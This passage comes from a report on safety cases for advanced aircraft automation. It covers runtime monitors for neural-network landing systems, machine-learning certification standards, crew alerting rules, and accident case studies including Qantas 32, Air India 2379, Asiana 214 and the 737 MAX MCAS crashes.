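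To simulate damage, the engineers had the software freeze one of the two horizontal tail surfaces. With only one side working, a command to pitch also made the aircraft roll. Pilots then tested the aircraft with the network off and with it on by flying in close formation with another aircraft, which requires small, precise corrections.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, two NASA engineers, reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the response in pitch, but that the pilots experienced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response get out of sync and amplify each other.

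The network and the pilot both adjust to the aircraft's response, so each changes the conditions the other is adjusting to. A simulation without a pilot could show the aircraft following the reference model more closely and still miss the oscillation. Evidence that such a controller handles well therefore has to include pilots doing demanding tasks. The tests were also less severe than real damage would be, because the tail was intact and the pilot could switch back to the conventional controller. A real collision might also bend the structure, disturb the airflow and disable sensors.

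### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

Status information for a trained controller must also include whether the present situation resembles those it was designed or trained for. Every sensor, computer and actuator may be working properly when the network encounters a kind of fog that was missing from its training images. Built-in tests would not detect this problem, and voting would not help if the duplicate networks had learned from the same images.

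Much of the recent work on this problem concerns camera-based landing. A neural network finds the corners of the runway in an image, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from them. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can throw off the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

The network can also output an uncertainty for each corner, but a low uncertainty is not evidence that the network can handle the image. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to estimate its own error. It learned from its mistakes on training images, so its estimates are reliable only for similar images. For example, a network trained without images of snow might place the corners on the edges of a cleared strip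 instead of the runway's edges, and still output a very low uncertainty.

For this reason, Valentin and colleagues added a consistency check borrowed from satellite navigation. The system calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from the predicted corners, works out where the corners should appear from that position and attitude, and rejects the result if the two sets of corners do not match. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and attitude use up six, which leaves two to reveal an error. The check can catch one misplaced corner, but it will accept four wrong corners if together they fit some other possible position.

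Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide the checks a system could make into three types:

- **Operating conditions.** The system checks whether the aircraft is where the designers intended the network to work, such as within three nautical miles of the runway and near the normal glide path.
- **Input data.** It checks whether the image resembles the training images.
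- **The network's own processing.** It looks inside the network, or at its output, for signs that it is making a mistake.

Different types of check catch different problems. A position check does not detect fog that blurs the image, because the aircraft's position is still correct. Training images also do not always match the intended conditions. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 runway images and found that only 64% fell within the specified approach path. They discarded the rest before training.

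Their check on input data measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. If the designers set each limit to exclude 1% of training images, the four limits together exclude between 1% and 4% of ordinary images, depending on how much they overlap. The network can still misinterpret an image that passes all four tests, and the check may reject images that the network would have handled correctly.

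Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tested a method that looks inside the network. It works in four steps:

1. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers.
2. An algorithm breaks these descriptions down into combinations of 512 recurring patterns.
3. The researchers sort the patterns using images from two simulators and two satellite sources. A pattern that behaves the same way across all four probably represents the runway itself. One that varies probably represents appearance, such as haze or colour.
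4. For each new image, a simple classifier checks which of 34 selected patterns are present and scores whether the network has found enough of what it needs.

About 78% of the 34 patterns were runway patterns. The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set, which means it correctly ranks a random pair of one suitable and one unsuitable image 96% of the time.

That sounds good, but it is not an error rate. The rates of false alarms and missed detections depend on where the designer sets the alarm threshold. As a rough guide, suppose the scores for suitable and unsuitable images follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.96 would then allow these combinations:

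| Suitable images rejected (false alarms) | Unsuitable images accepted (missed detections) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 73% |

The real scores may be distributed differently. A camera takes many images during an approach, but that may not help much, because a detector that gets one image of a runway wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. A detector like this could add a useful warning to a landing system that has other sources of position data, but it is far from good enough to be the only protection against a catastrophic error.

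### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Aviation standards grade software by the harm its failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could have catastrophic effects, B for hazardous effects, C for major and D for minor. Current guidance on machine learning mostly goes no higher than level C, and much of it is still in draft.

| Document | Latest status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
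| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | General requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft from June 2026 | Technical guidance, now including advanced automation |
| FAA's roadmap | Version I, from 2024 | Principles and plans |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Machine learning completed before flight, up to level C |
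| York's SACE guidance | Version 1.1, from July 2026 | Safety cases for autonomous systems |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its rules partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it has in mind. Developers should define the system's intended function and operating limits, show that their data represent those conditions, test how the model performs on new and disturbed inputs, and plan how to detect declining performance in service. EASA adds that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because that person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

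The draft concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August, goes further than earlier issues by covering reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). However, Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will initially accept only applications without machine learning at levels A or B, which apply to critical functions. They report that EASA also requires training to be finished before flight.

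The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, noted that the agency made no predictions about how fast aviation would adopt AI, while EASA's roadmap anticipated fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Version I of the FAA roadmap, which still appears to be the latest, expects existing rules for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, although developers will need new methods to show compliance. It treats learning AI as a research topic that may require new rules, such as rules requiring active performance monitoring or repeated certification.

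In one early project, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including the network's operating limits, training data and test results. The companies and regulators deliberately chose an easy case, a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. The project is therefore little help in deciding how to approve a network that moves the control surfaces.

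ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to be a common standard for both regulators. The seventh draft, presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), excludes learning in flight and anything above level C. At the time of the presentation, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December as the target, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

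According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's more basic concern is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and has too little about the finished model. The agency wants requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, including expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and behaviour outside its intended conditions. York's outline for adaptive control takes a similar approach, which is probably the right one.

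Some research already addresses levels stricter than C. The July 2026 report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* develops a safety argument for a hypothetical level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. A worked argument like this can show regulators what evidence they would need, but it does not supply that evidence.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is voluntary guidance from York that covers all kinds of autonomous systems, including cars and ships. The July update mainly revised the advice on verification. The guidance splits the safety case into one argument for operation within the intended conditions and another for operation outside them. The second argument has to show that the system recognizes the boundary of those conditions,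 crosses it safely and has a plan for minimizing risk once outside.

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to consider what happens if the system recognizes the boundary too early, too late, by mistake or not at all. They also warn about rapid switching when conditions fluctuate around the limit, and suggest that the system may need to treat itself as outside the boundary for a minimum time. They recommend a safety margin because sensors are slow and inexact. For example, a drone designed for winds below 15 kilometres per hour might treat 12 as its limit. Setting a margin is straightforward for wind speed, which a sensor can measure, but much harder for a neural network's familiarity with an image, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

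## How the system tells pilots about its condition

When an advanced autopilot detects a fault, or detects that it has reached the limits of its intended conditions, that information is at first only in a computer. Claim 3.1 of the overall argument is that displays and alerts pass it on to the pilots. Claim 3.3 is that the pilots can then recognize the situation and act in time. The information can be lost at several points between detection and the pilots' response, and a safety case needs different evidence for each.

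### Five steps from the computer to the pilot

If a leak slowly empties one of an airliner's three hydraulic systems, the other two can still move the control surfaces. But the pilots need to know about the leak, because they may want to land sooner.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registered | A switch detects low pressure | The switch sticks, or trips at healthy pressure | The tests and analysis that support claim 2 |
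| 2. Selected | Software decides that the pilots should know, and how urgently | A rule meant to block false alarms also blocks a real one | A list of every rule that delays or blocks an alert, with tests of each |
| 3. Shown | A light and a message come on, and a tone sounds | The same fault cuts power to the display | Tests in which engineers cause both failures together |
| 4. Noticed | A pilot sees or hears the alert | The pilot is busy, or several alarms are sounding | Simulator trials with pilots who do not expect the fault |
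| 5. Interpreted | The pilot works out what has gone and what to do | The pilot blames the wrong system or thinks the alert is false | Trials that record what pilots believed as well as what they did |

The later steps have all caused trouble on real aircraft. On the A340 whose engines lost power in 2005, the warning computer discarded the low-fuel signal (step 2). On many Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, the alert that warns pilots when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree could not appear (step 3). Nobody can be sure whether the pilots of Air France flight 447 failed to notice the stall warning or did not believe it (step 4 or 5).

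If each of the five steps succeeds 99% of the time once the previous one has, the pilot ends up with the right understanding 95% of the time. If the pilot's noticing and interpreting each succeed only 90% of the time, the figure falls to 79%, and perfect sensors, software and displays would raise it only to 81%. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from noticing and interpreting. The FAA does not think it feasible to calculate a probability of error for these two steps, so a safety case depends on trials for them.

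### What the rules require

Three airworthiness rules cover most of this chain. They have the same numbers and nearly the same content in the US and European codes. Rule 25.1309 requires manufacturers to give crews information about unsafe system conditions in time to correct them, and to design displays and controls that minimize crew errors.

Rule 25.1322 ranks alerts by urgency. The European version has three ranks and appears, with its official guidance, in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*.

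| Rank | What the pilots must do | Colour | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Know immediately and respond immediately | Red | An engine is on fire |
| Caution | Know immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow | One of three hydraulic systems has lost pressure |
| Advisory | Know, and perhaps respond later | Anything except red or green | A spare pump has stopped |

Warnings and cautions must reach the pilots through at least two senses, for example with a light and a tone. The guidance adds a group of "time-critical" warnings for dangers such as approaching terrain. Each should have its own voice message or tone and its own symbol in front of each pilot, so that neither pilot has to look elsewhere to find out what is wrong.

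Under the guidance, analysts also have to consider any single failure that disables both a system and its alert, and look for alerts that could mislead pilots. For example, there should be no foreseeable way for pilots to mistake one engine's fire warning for another's.

Rule 25.1329 covers the autopilot. Pilots must be able to see the current mode, any armed mode (one ready to engage), and any change that the system makes on its own. The warning after the autopilot disconnects must be distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. When the autothrottle disconnects, a caution is enough. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), which explains how manufacturers can comply, has separate guidance on drawing pilots' attention to mode changes that matter operationally.

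Mode changes need this attention because they often happen when nothing has failed. An autopilot that switches from climbing to holding altitude may be working exactly as designed. A pilot who misses the change will be wrong about what the aircraft will do next, even though steps 1 to 3 have worked.

### What to hold back and what to show first

Unnecessary alerts make other alerts harder to notice, and pilots who get frequent false alerts learn to ignore real ones. EASA therefore advises against alerting the crew to conditions they do not need to know about. For example, an alert may be unnecessary when one of several sensors fails, but there should be one when the only sensor fails.

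This supports the A330's practice of rejecting a bad air data source without a message. But voting works less well with two sources, and the pilots do not know they have lost this margin. An advisory would be a reasonable compromise where the next failure would disconnect the autopilot.

Designers also delay some alerts. During takeoff, for instance, a message about a minor fault could lead a pilot to brake hard at high speed, which may be more dangerous than the fault. EASA asks for analyses and tests showing that delayed and blocked alerts do not harm safety. For the A340's fuel warning, such an analysis would have had to cover the case where a fuel computer is faulty but the system rates it as healthy.

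Pilots sometimes need to silence an alert themselves because the alerting function has failed and the noise is interfering with flying. The rule requires a way to do this that a pilot could not use by accident or out of habit. The cockpit must then show clearly that someone has suppressed the alert.

When several alerts remain, time-critical warnings normally come first, followed by other warnings, cautions and advisories. If possible, only one sound should play at a time, and each should finish before the next begins, unless a more urgent alert cannot wait. Pilots must be able to find the most recent or most urgent message in each rank on the screen. The ranking can change with the phase of flight.

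Ordering alerts by urgency is sensible, but the most urgent alert may not identify the cause of the problem. The loss of one electrical supply can produce a dozen messages about equipment that has lost power. If the alert for the supply ranks low, a pilot who works down the list will deal with several symptoms before reaching the cause. Software can group the symptoms under the cause, but only for combinations of failures that its designers have worked out. A team could review the 190 possible pairs of failures among 20 systems one by one, but not the more than one million possible combinations of any size.

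### The failed part or the lost capability

A message can name the part that failed or the capability the aircraft has lost as a result. The made-up messages below show the difference.

| Failed part or internal state | Lost capability |
|---|---|
| Radio altimeter fault | Automatic landing not available |
| Hydraulic system 1 pressure low | Longer runway needed |
| Alternate law | Stall protection lost |

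The messages on the right are more useful for deciding what to do next. Those on the left help a pilot choose a checklist, judge what another failure would do, and spot a message that cannot be right. Rule 25.1322 in effect calls for both, because it requires alerts to let the crew identify the condition and determine the appropriate action.

One of the Air France 447 pilots mentioned alternate law, the flight control mode the aircraft had entered. A plain message that stall protection was lost might have helped the crew more than the mode's name, but it might also have added to what they had to read.

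Capability messages are harder to get right because they depend on a correct list of what each function needs. Two faults that each leave automatic landing available may together rule it out. If the software checks them separately, it will wrongly show that the aircraft can still land itself. A safety case for these messages therefore needs tests of fault combinations, including the least obvious ones.

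### Warning before the autopilot disconnects

If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot keeps the wings level by holding more and more opposite aileron (the surface that rolls the aircraft). This hides the problem from the pilots, who see a steady aircraft. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the correction may disappear and the aircraft may roll sharply as the pilots take control. The FAA guidance has a section on alerting pilots to such conditions beforehand, which it calls "bark before bite".

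The time this gives the pilots is:

warning time = (autopilot's limit − alert threshold) ÷ rate at which the correction grows

Suppose an autopilot can hold at most 10 degrees of aileron, and ice increases the amount needed by half a degree per minute. An alert at 6 degrees gives the pilots eight minutes to take the controls and leave the icy air, while an alert at 9 degrees gives them two. But if an ordinary fuel imbalance can require 4 degrees, an alert at 3 would sound on healthy flights. A designer could instead base the alert on the predicted time to the limit, which would give earlier notice when the correction is growing quickly.

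An alert that triggers when the autopilot's correction passes a threshold is relatively easy to provide, since the autopilot already computes that correction. But no threshold helps much with a sudden failure. On Air France 447, the pilots' first notice of the problem was the autopilot disconnecting.

### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc in its second engine burst. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) describes how one fragment cut a bundle of wires in the left wing. Another cut a bundle under the fuselage that included backup wires for some of the same systems. Damage to the hydraulic and electrical supplies then affected systems that the engine failure had not directly damaged.

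The pilots heard two bangs. Their electronic monitor, which lists faults and the steps for handling them, showed an overheating turbine, and a multitude of other messages soon followed. Several of the indications were hard to use:

- **A warning that vanished.** The procedure for the overheating turbine required the pilots to reduce thrust and watch the engine for 30 seconds. During that time, the first officer saw a fire warning for one or two seconds. The display then returned to the overheat message and started the 30 seconds again. Investigators later found that a short-lived oil fire had burned inside the engine's lower cover, so the warning may have been correct.
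- **A confirmation that never came.** The pilots carried out the discharge procedure twice for each of the engine's two fire extinguishers. Each time, they got no confirmation. From the cockpit, this could have meant that the extinguisher had not worked or that the damage had cut off the signal reporting that it had.
- **Automation that had stopped.** The captain expected the autothrottle to reduce thrust as the aircraft levelled off. It was no longer active, so the captain moved the thrust levers by hand.
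- **Labels for internal states.** The display put two of the remaining engines in "degraded" mode and one in "alternate" mode, meaning that some air or engine data were missing. Neither label shows how much thrust an engine can still produce.

The pilots requested about 30 minutes from air traffic control to work through the messages. They could wait because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel. Before landing, they also tested how it handled, which showed them directly what it could still do. They landed safely, and the ATSB found that the crew had managed the emergency as a competent team.

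This is good evidence that pilots can cope with many alerts when they have time and help. The crew had more help than usual because a training exercise had put five pilots in the cockpit. In a reduced-crew operation, one pilot would have to fly, talk to air traffic control and read the messages. Ranking the messages by urgency would help that pilot decide where to start, but it would not reduce their number.

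The accident also affects how engineers should test alerts. The damage exceeded what the regulators' model for burst engines then predicted, so if a manufacturer had tested its displays only with the failures in that model, the tests would have been too easy. Better tests would cut wires and supplies in many combinations, including some with no known cause, and measure how long pilots take to find the few messages that should change their plan.

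### Air India flight 2379

On 4 August 2026, an Airbus A320 was cruising at 36,000 feet on a flight from Phuket to Delhi with 145 people on board. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) gives this sequence of events.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:02:43 | The flight control system registers the loss of the green hydraulic system |
| 04:02:47 | It registers the loss of the blue and yellow systems |
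| 04:02:48 | The autopilot disconnects, and a repeating chime sounds |
| 04:02:51 | A stall warning sounds for two seconds |
| About 04:02:52 | The blue system recovers, and the other two follow within seconds |

The aircraft rose 372 feet above its assigned altitude and then fell 292 feet below it. The seat belt signs were off. Medical staff in Delhi treated 24 people, four of whom had serious injuries.

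Airbus's initial analysis found that the pilots could not use the elevators or ailerons for about four seconds, according to The Express Tribune's *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The aircraft pitched up during that time, and the first officer's full nose-down command had "no direct response".

The exact order of events is less certain. Telangana Today's *AI's Phuket-Delhi plane faced multiple hydraulic failures* (2026) reports Airbus's times, which show that all three systems failed within two seconds and recovered at 04:02:51. *Airbus flags hydraulics failure in AI2379 plunge* (Raj, 2026) reports that the first officer pushed the stick forward after stall warnings. According to the Indian investigators' times, the stall warning began about a second before the first system recovered. If that is right and the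 push came after the warning, the pilots had been without their controls for most of the four seconds before the push.

The cause is unknown, and so is whether the pressure really fell. Each hydraulic system has a transmitter that measures pressure and two switches that detect low pressure. Telangana Today reports that Airbus attributed the event to a loss of pressure, citing low readings from at least two switches. The pressure may have dropped in three systems that share no fluid, or the switches may have tripped at normal pressure, in which case the computers may have stopped using actuators that still worked. Either way, the failures probably had a common cause. Airbus asked Air India to test both the hydraulics and the sensors, and said the wiring might need checking too. The transmitter readings, if the recorders captured them, could help show whether the pressure fell.

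The other evidence is ambiguous. The aircraft recorded low fluid levels in the blue and yellow reservoirs, which could indicate a real hydraulic problem, but the fluid may have moved away from its sensors as the aircraft dropped. The upset may have caused a message about the emergency exits, since investigators found a broken exit handle. The aircraft had left Phuket with an open maintenance item on the unit that lets the green and yellow systems pressurize each other. That unit cannot feed the blue system, so a fault in it alone would not explain all three losses. The captain later tested positive for a psychoactive substance, but nobody has established a link to the event.

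Whatever the cause turns out to be, alerts could have done little during the upset. The chime sounded about four seconds before the first hydraulic system recovered. In that time, a pilot might notice it and grab the stick, but could hardly read three hydraulic messages and find a checklist. The recorded warnings identified both the failed parts (the hydraulic systems) and something closer to the lost capability (both elevators), but neither kind would have restored control. For faults this fast, a safety case has to depend on preventing the common cause and on what the automation does as control returns. For example, if a pilot is still holding full nose-down when the elevators start working again, the system might need to apply the command gradually. Investigators have not established whether a pilot was holding full nose-down at that point on flight 2379.

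The alerts mattered more after the event than during it. The AAIB reports that the aircraft returned to normal operation and the crew assessed the situation in the cabin and continued to Delhi, landing almost an hour and a half later. The first notification to investigators described turbulence, although neither the crew nor air traffic control had reported bad weather. Rule 25.1322 requires the system to remove an alert once its condition ends, which keeps old messages from cluttering the screen. But a fault that disappears without explanation can return, and a pilot choosing between the nearest airport and the planned destination needs to know that it happened. The manufacturer should therefore test what pilots understand both while the alarm is sounding and after a brief fault has cleared.

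## What pilots must understand about capabilities and limits

An alert is useful only to a pilot who knows what it means. Claim 3.2 of the overall argument is that pilots know from training what each mode and each lost function means for them. "Pilots understand the autopilot" is too vague to test, so a safety case has to break it down into specific things that a pilot either knows or doesn't.

### Five claims to test

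| Pilots know | A question that tests it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What each mode controls | Is the autothrottle holding the speed, or is the pitch of the nose? | The manual's entry for each mode, and pilots' answers when an instructor pauses a simulator session |
| What it does not protect against | Will anything stop the aircraft from getting too slow in this mode? | The manual's list of missing protections, and simulator trials in which the speed slowly drops |
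| What it does without a command | What could make the aircraft change mode or move its trim? | A check of the manual against the design documents, and line data on how pilots react to automatic mode changes |
| What makes it disconnect | What happens if the airspeed readings disagree? | Training records of surprise disconnections, and line data on real ones |
| How to override it | How do you stop this movement, and can it start again? | Simulator trials with realistic control forces and alerts |

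Line data are records from ordinary airline flights, such as flight recorder data and pilots' own reports.

Each kind of evidence has a weakness. A manual shows that the manufacturer supplied the information, but pilots may not remember it. A training record shows only that a pilot completed an exercise, which was not enough on Air France flight 447. Simulator trials can cover rare failures, but pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Evidence from ordinary flights avoids that problem, but the most dangerous failures hardly ever occur on them.

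Evidence from one airline may not apply to another. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes two airlines that both flew the Airbus A330 but under different rules. One banned open descent (a mode in which the engines idle and the pitch of the nose controls the speed) below 1,000 feet, and the other banned it only below 500. A trial at the first airline would provide little evidence of how pilots at the second handle that mode below 1,000 feet.

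Examiners should write the test questions from the design documents. If they use the pilots' manual instead, the test will also omit any function the manual leaves out.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft was working properly. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, and the crew were making a visual approach because the radio signal that normally guides the descent was out of service.

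1. The aircraft was too high. At about 1,600 feet, the pilot selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel.
2. The crew had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. The autothrottle changed to "hold", a mode in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them.
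5. The pilot expected the autothrottle to maintain the target speed of 137 knots. The speed fell more than 30 knots below that, and the crew tried to climb away too late.

The cockpit displayed the word "hold", but the pilots did not act on it. The NTSB concluded in 2014 that the crew had mismanaged the descent and failed to monitor the airspeed. It listed the complexity of the autopilot and autothrottle as a contributing factor, along with inadequate descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. Boeing's manual for the newer 787 already warned that the autothrottle would not "wake up" in hold mode, however far the speed was from the target.

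The pilot's belief was a reasonable generalization. In most situations the 777's autothrottle does add thrust when the aircraft gets too slow, so ordinary flying would rarely have corrected the belief. A safety case should pay particular attention to exceptions like this, because experience makes pilots more confident in the general rule without teaching them where it fails.

### How common mode confusion is

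In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots often failed to check a mode after selecting it, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. A brighter display might help pilots check the mode and notice changes, but it probably would not help them understand what the mode means.

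In 2013, a working group set up by the FAA and industry published a broader study of 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. According to a draft that the Associated Press reported on in 2011, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automation in more than 60% of the accidents. The final report had 28 findings, including that pilots still confused modes and sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to step in.

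The 60% figure combines two problems and is a share of accidents, so it does not give the chance that a pilot will misunderstand a mode on a given flight. To estimate that chance, a manufacturer would need observations of its own system. The FAA's 2025 framework still lists complex mode selection and awareness among the challenges of automation, but contains no newer figures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

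The pilots of Asiana 214 misunderstood an automation mode that their training had covered. Most Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not know that one of the aircraft's flight control functions existed. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer, the large adjustable surface on the tail that sets the aircraft's trim, or balance in pitch. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version worked:

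1. MCAS could act when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. If the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer to lower the nose, for about ten seconds in the accidents.
3. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

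A separate pair of cutout switches disabled all electric trim. Pilots would then have to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer.

#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two levels below catastrophic. It based this classification on the assumptions that pilots would easily recognize the stabilizer movement, counter it with the control column, immediately trim away the extra force, and follow a memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the movement continued. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

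Boeing had pilots assess the failure in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots felt the column forces and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In flight, that reading would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had several problems to solve instead of the one clear problem in the simulator, and most of their alerts pointed to something other than the trim.

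The classification also affected the design. A higher classification would have made it much harder to justify relying on one sensor, because of the rule against catastrophic single failures. The assumption that pilots would respond correctly therefore helped remove the main reason for a second sensor. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016, pilots assessed the failure in a simulator again, and Boeing left the classification unchanged.

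#### How fast pilots were expected to react

The FAA guidance that the NTSB quotes assumes "immediate action" but gives no number of seconds. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators reported an assumed response within three seconds, while the House Transportation Committee (2020) put it at four. The figures may differ because only one includes about a second for noticing the problem.

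The committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the failure in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". CBS News reported that the finding dated from 2012 and appeared in six internal reports, but that Boeing never told the FAA or its customers. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

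If the stabilizer moves at a steady rate for ten seconds, a pilot who responds after four seconds stops it 40% of the way through, while one who takes ten seconds has to deal with the full movement. One slow response is not enough to estimate how long airline pilots would take, but it was a strong defeater for the claim that they would react in four seconds. Boeing should have resolved this defeater by running more trials with ordinary airline pilots and the alerts included.

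Pilots also had no description of MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the function. As a result, the FAA left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals and training materials then omitted it too.

#### Three flights with the same kind of fault

| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What the crew did | Result |
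|---|---|---|---|
| The Lion Air flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered two movements, then apparently used the cutout switches while still out of trim | 157 people died |

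None of the three crews carried out the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first movement, although Boeing had assumed they would. The captain who landed safely found the answer partly by experiment. After using the cutout switches, the captain turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched the trim off again.

The Ethiopian crew should have had more information, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the trim switched off for the rest of the flight. The order did not name MCAS. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned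 the trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

Asking pilots to name the right switch is too easy a test of the claim that they can override the automation. They also have to know what state the aircraft should be in before they use the switch, and what will happen if they turn the system back on.

#### What has changed since

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

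- Require Boeing to review every 737 MAX assessment that assumed immediate, correct action by pilots. The review should consider all the alerts that could accompany the failure, and Boeing should change the design, procedures or training where needed.
- Require the same for all other airliners with US approval.
- Tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- Develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures.
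- Write those methods into the certification rules and guidance.
- Develop design standards for tools that direct pilots to the most important failure.
- Require such tools on airliners.

Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The manuals describe it, and pilots train for it in a simulator.

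A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required new airliners to have modern crew alerting systems. AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications* reports that Congress later exempted the last two versions of the MAX because Boeing wanted all versions to have similar cockpits. Boeing's concern is reasonable under claim 3.2, since a pilot who flies two versions with different alerts has more to learn and could confuse them. But the exemption also keeps an older alerting system on new aircraft.

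In return, Congress required every MAX to have a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which calculates an extra value to compare with the sensors, and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed alerts. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), new aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, and no MAX may fly without them once three years have passed since that approval.

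Boeing finished the planned certification flights for the 737-10 in July 2026 (Boeing, *737-10 completes final certification flight*, 2026). The deputy chief pilot for the 737 expects the new sensor system to shorten a checklist that is now extensive (Boeing, *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload*, 2026). The company also agreed to update its safety assessments of key systems, including those it had carried over unchanged from earlier models (Boeing, *The 737 MAX certification testing you don’t see*, 2026). In August, the FAA (2026) approved the smaller 737-7 after requiring changes to its flight control software and crew alerts.

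These changes make the same accident much less likely. The general assumption about pilots has changed less. FAA guidance still lets analysts assume that pilots will respond correctly if the indication is recognizable and the workload is manageable. Whether that is safe depends on how the manufacturer tests those two conditions, and the FAA's statement on the 737-7 includes no figures for how quickly pilots responded.

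### What it means for a pilot to know something

A pilot who lacks the right information may hold a false belief or may never have considered the question. Seth Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe developed a formal logic to separate these cases, and Alves and colleagues examined it in an appendix to their study. Its main categories apply to MCAS like this:

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
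| Knowledge | The pilot believes something, and it is true | The pilot knows that MCAS will act again in five seconds |
| False belief | The pilot believes something, and it is false | The pilot thinks that using the trim switches has stopped MCAS for good |
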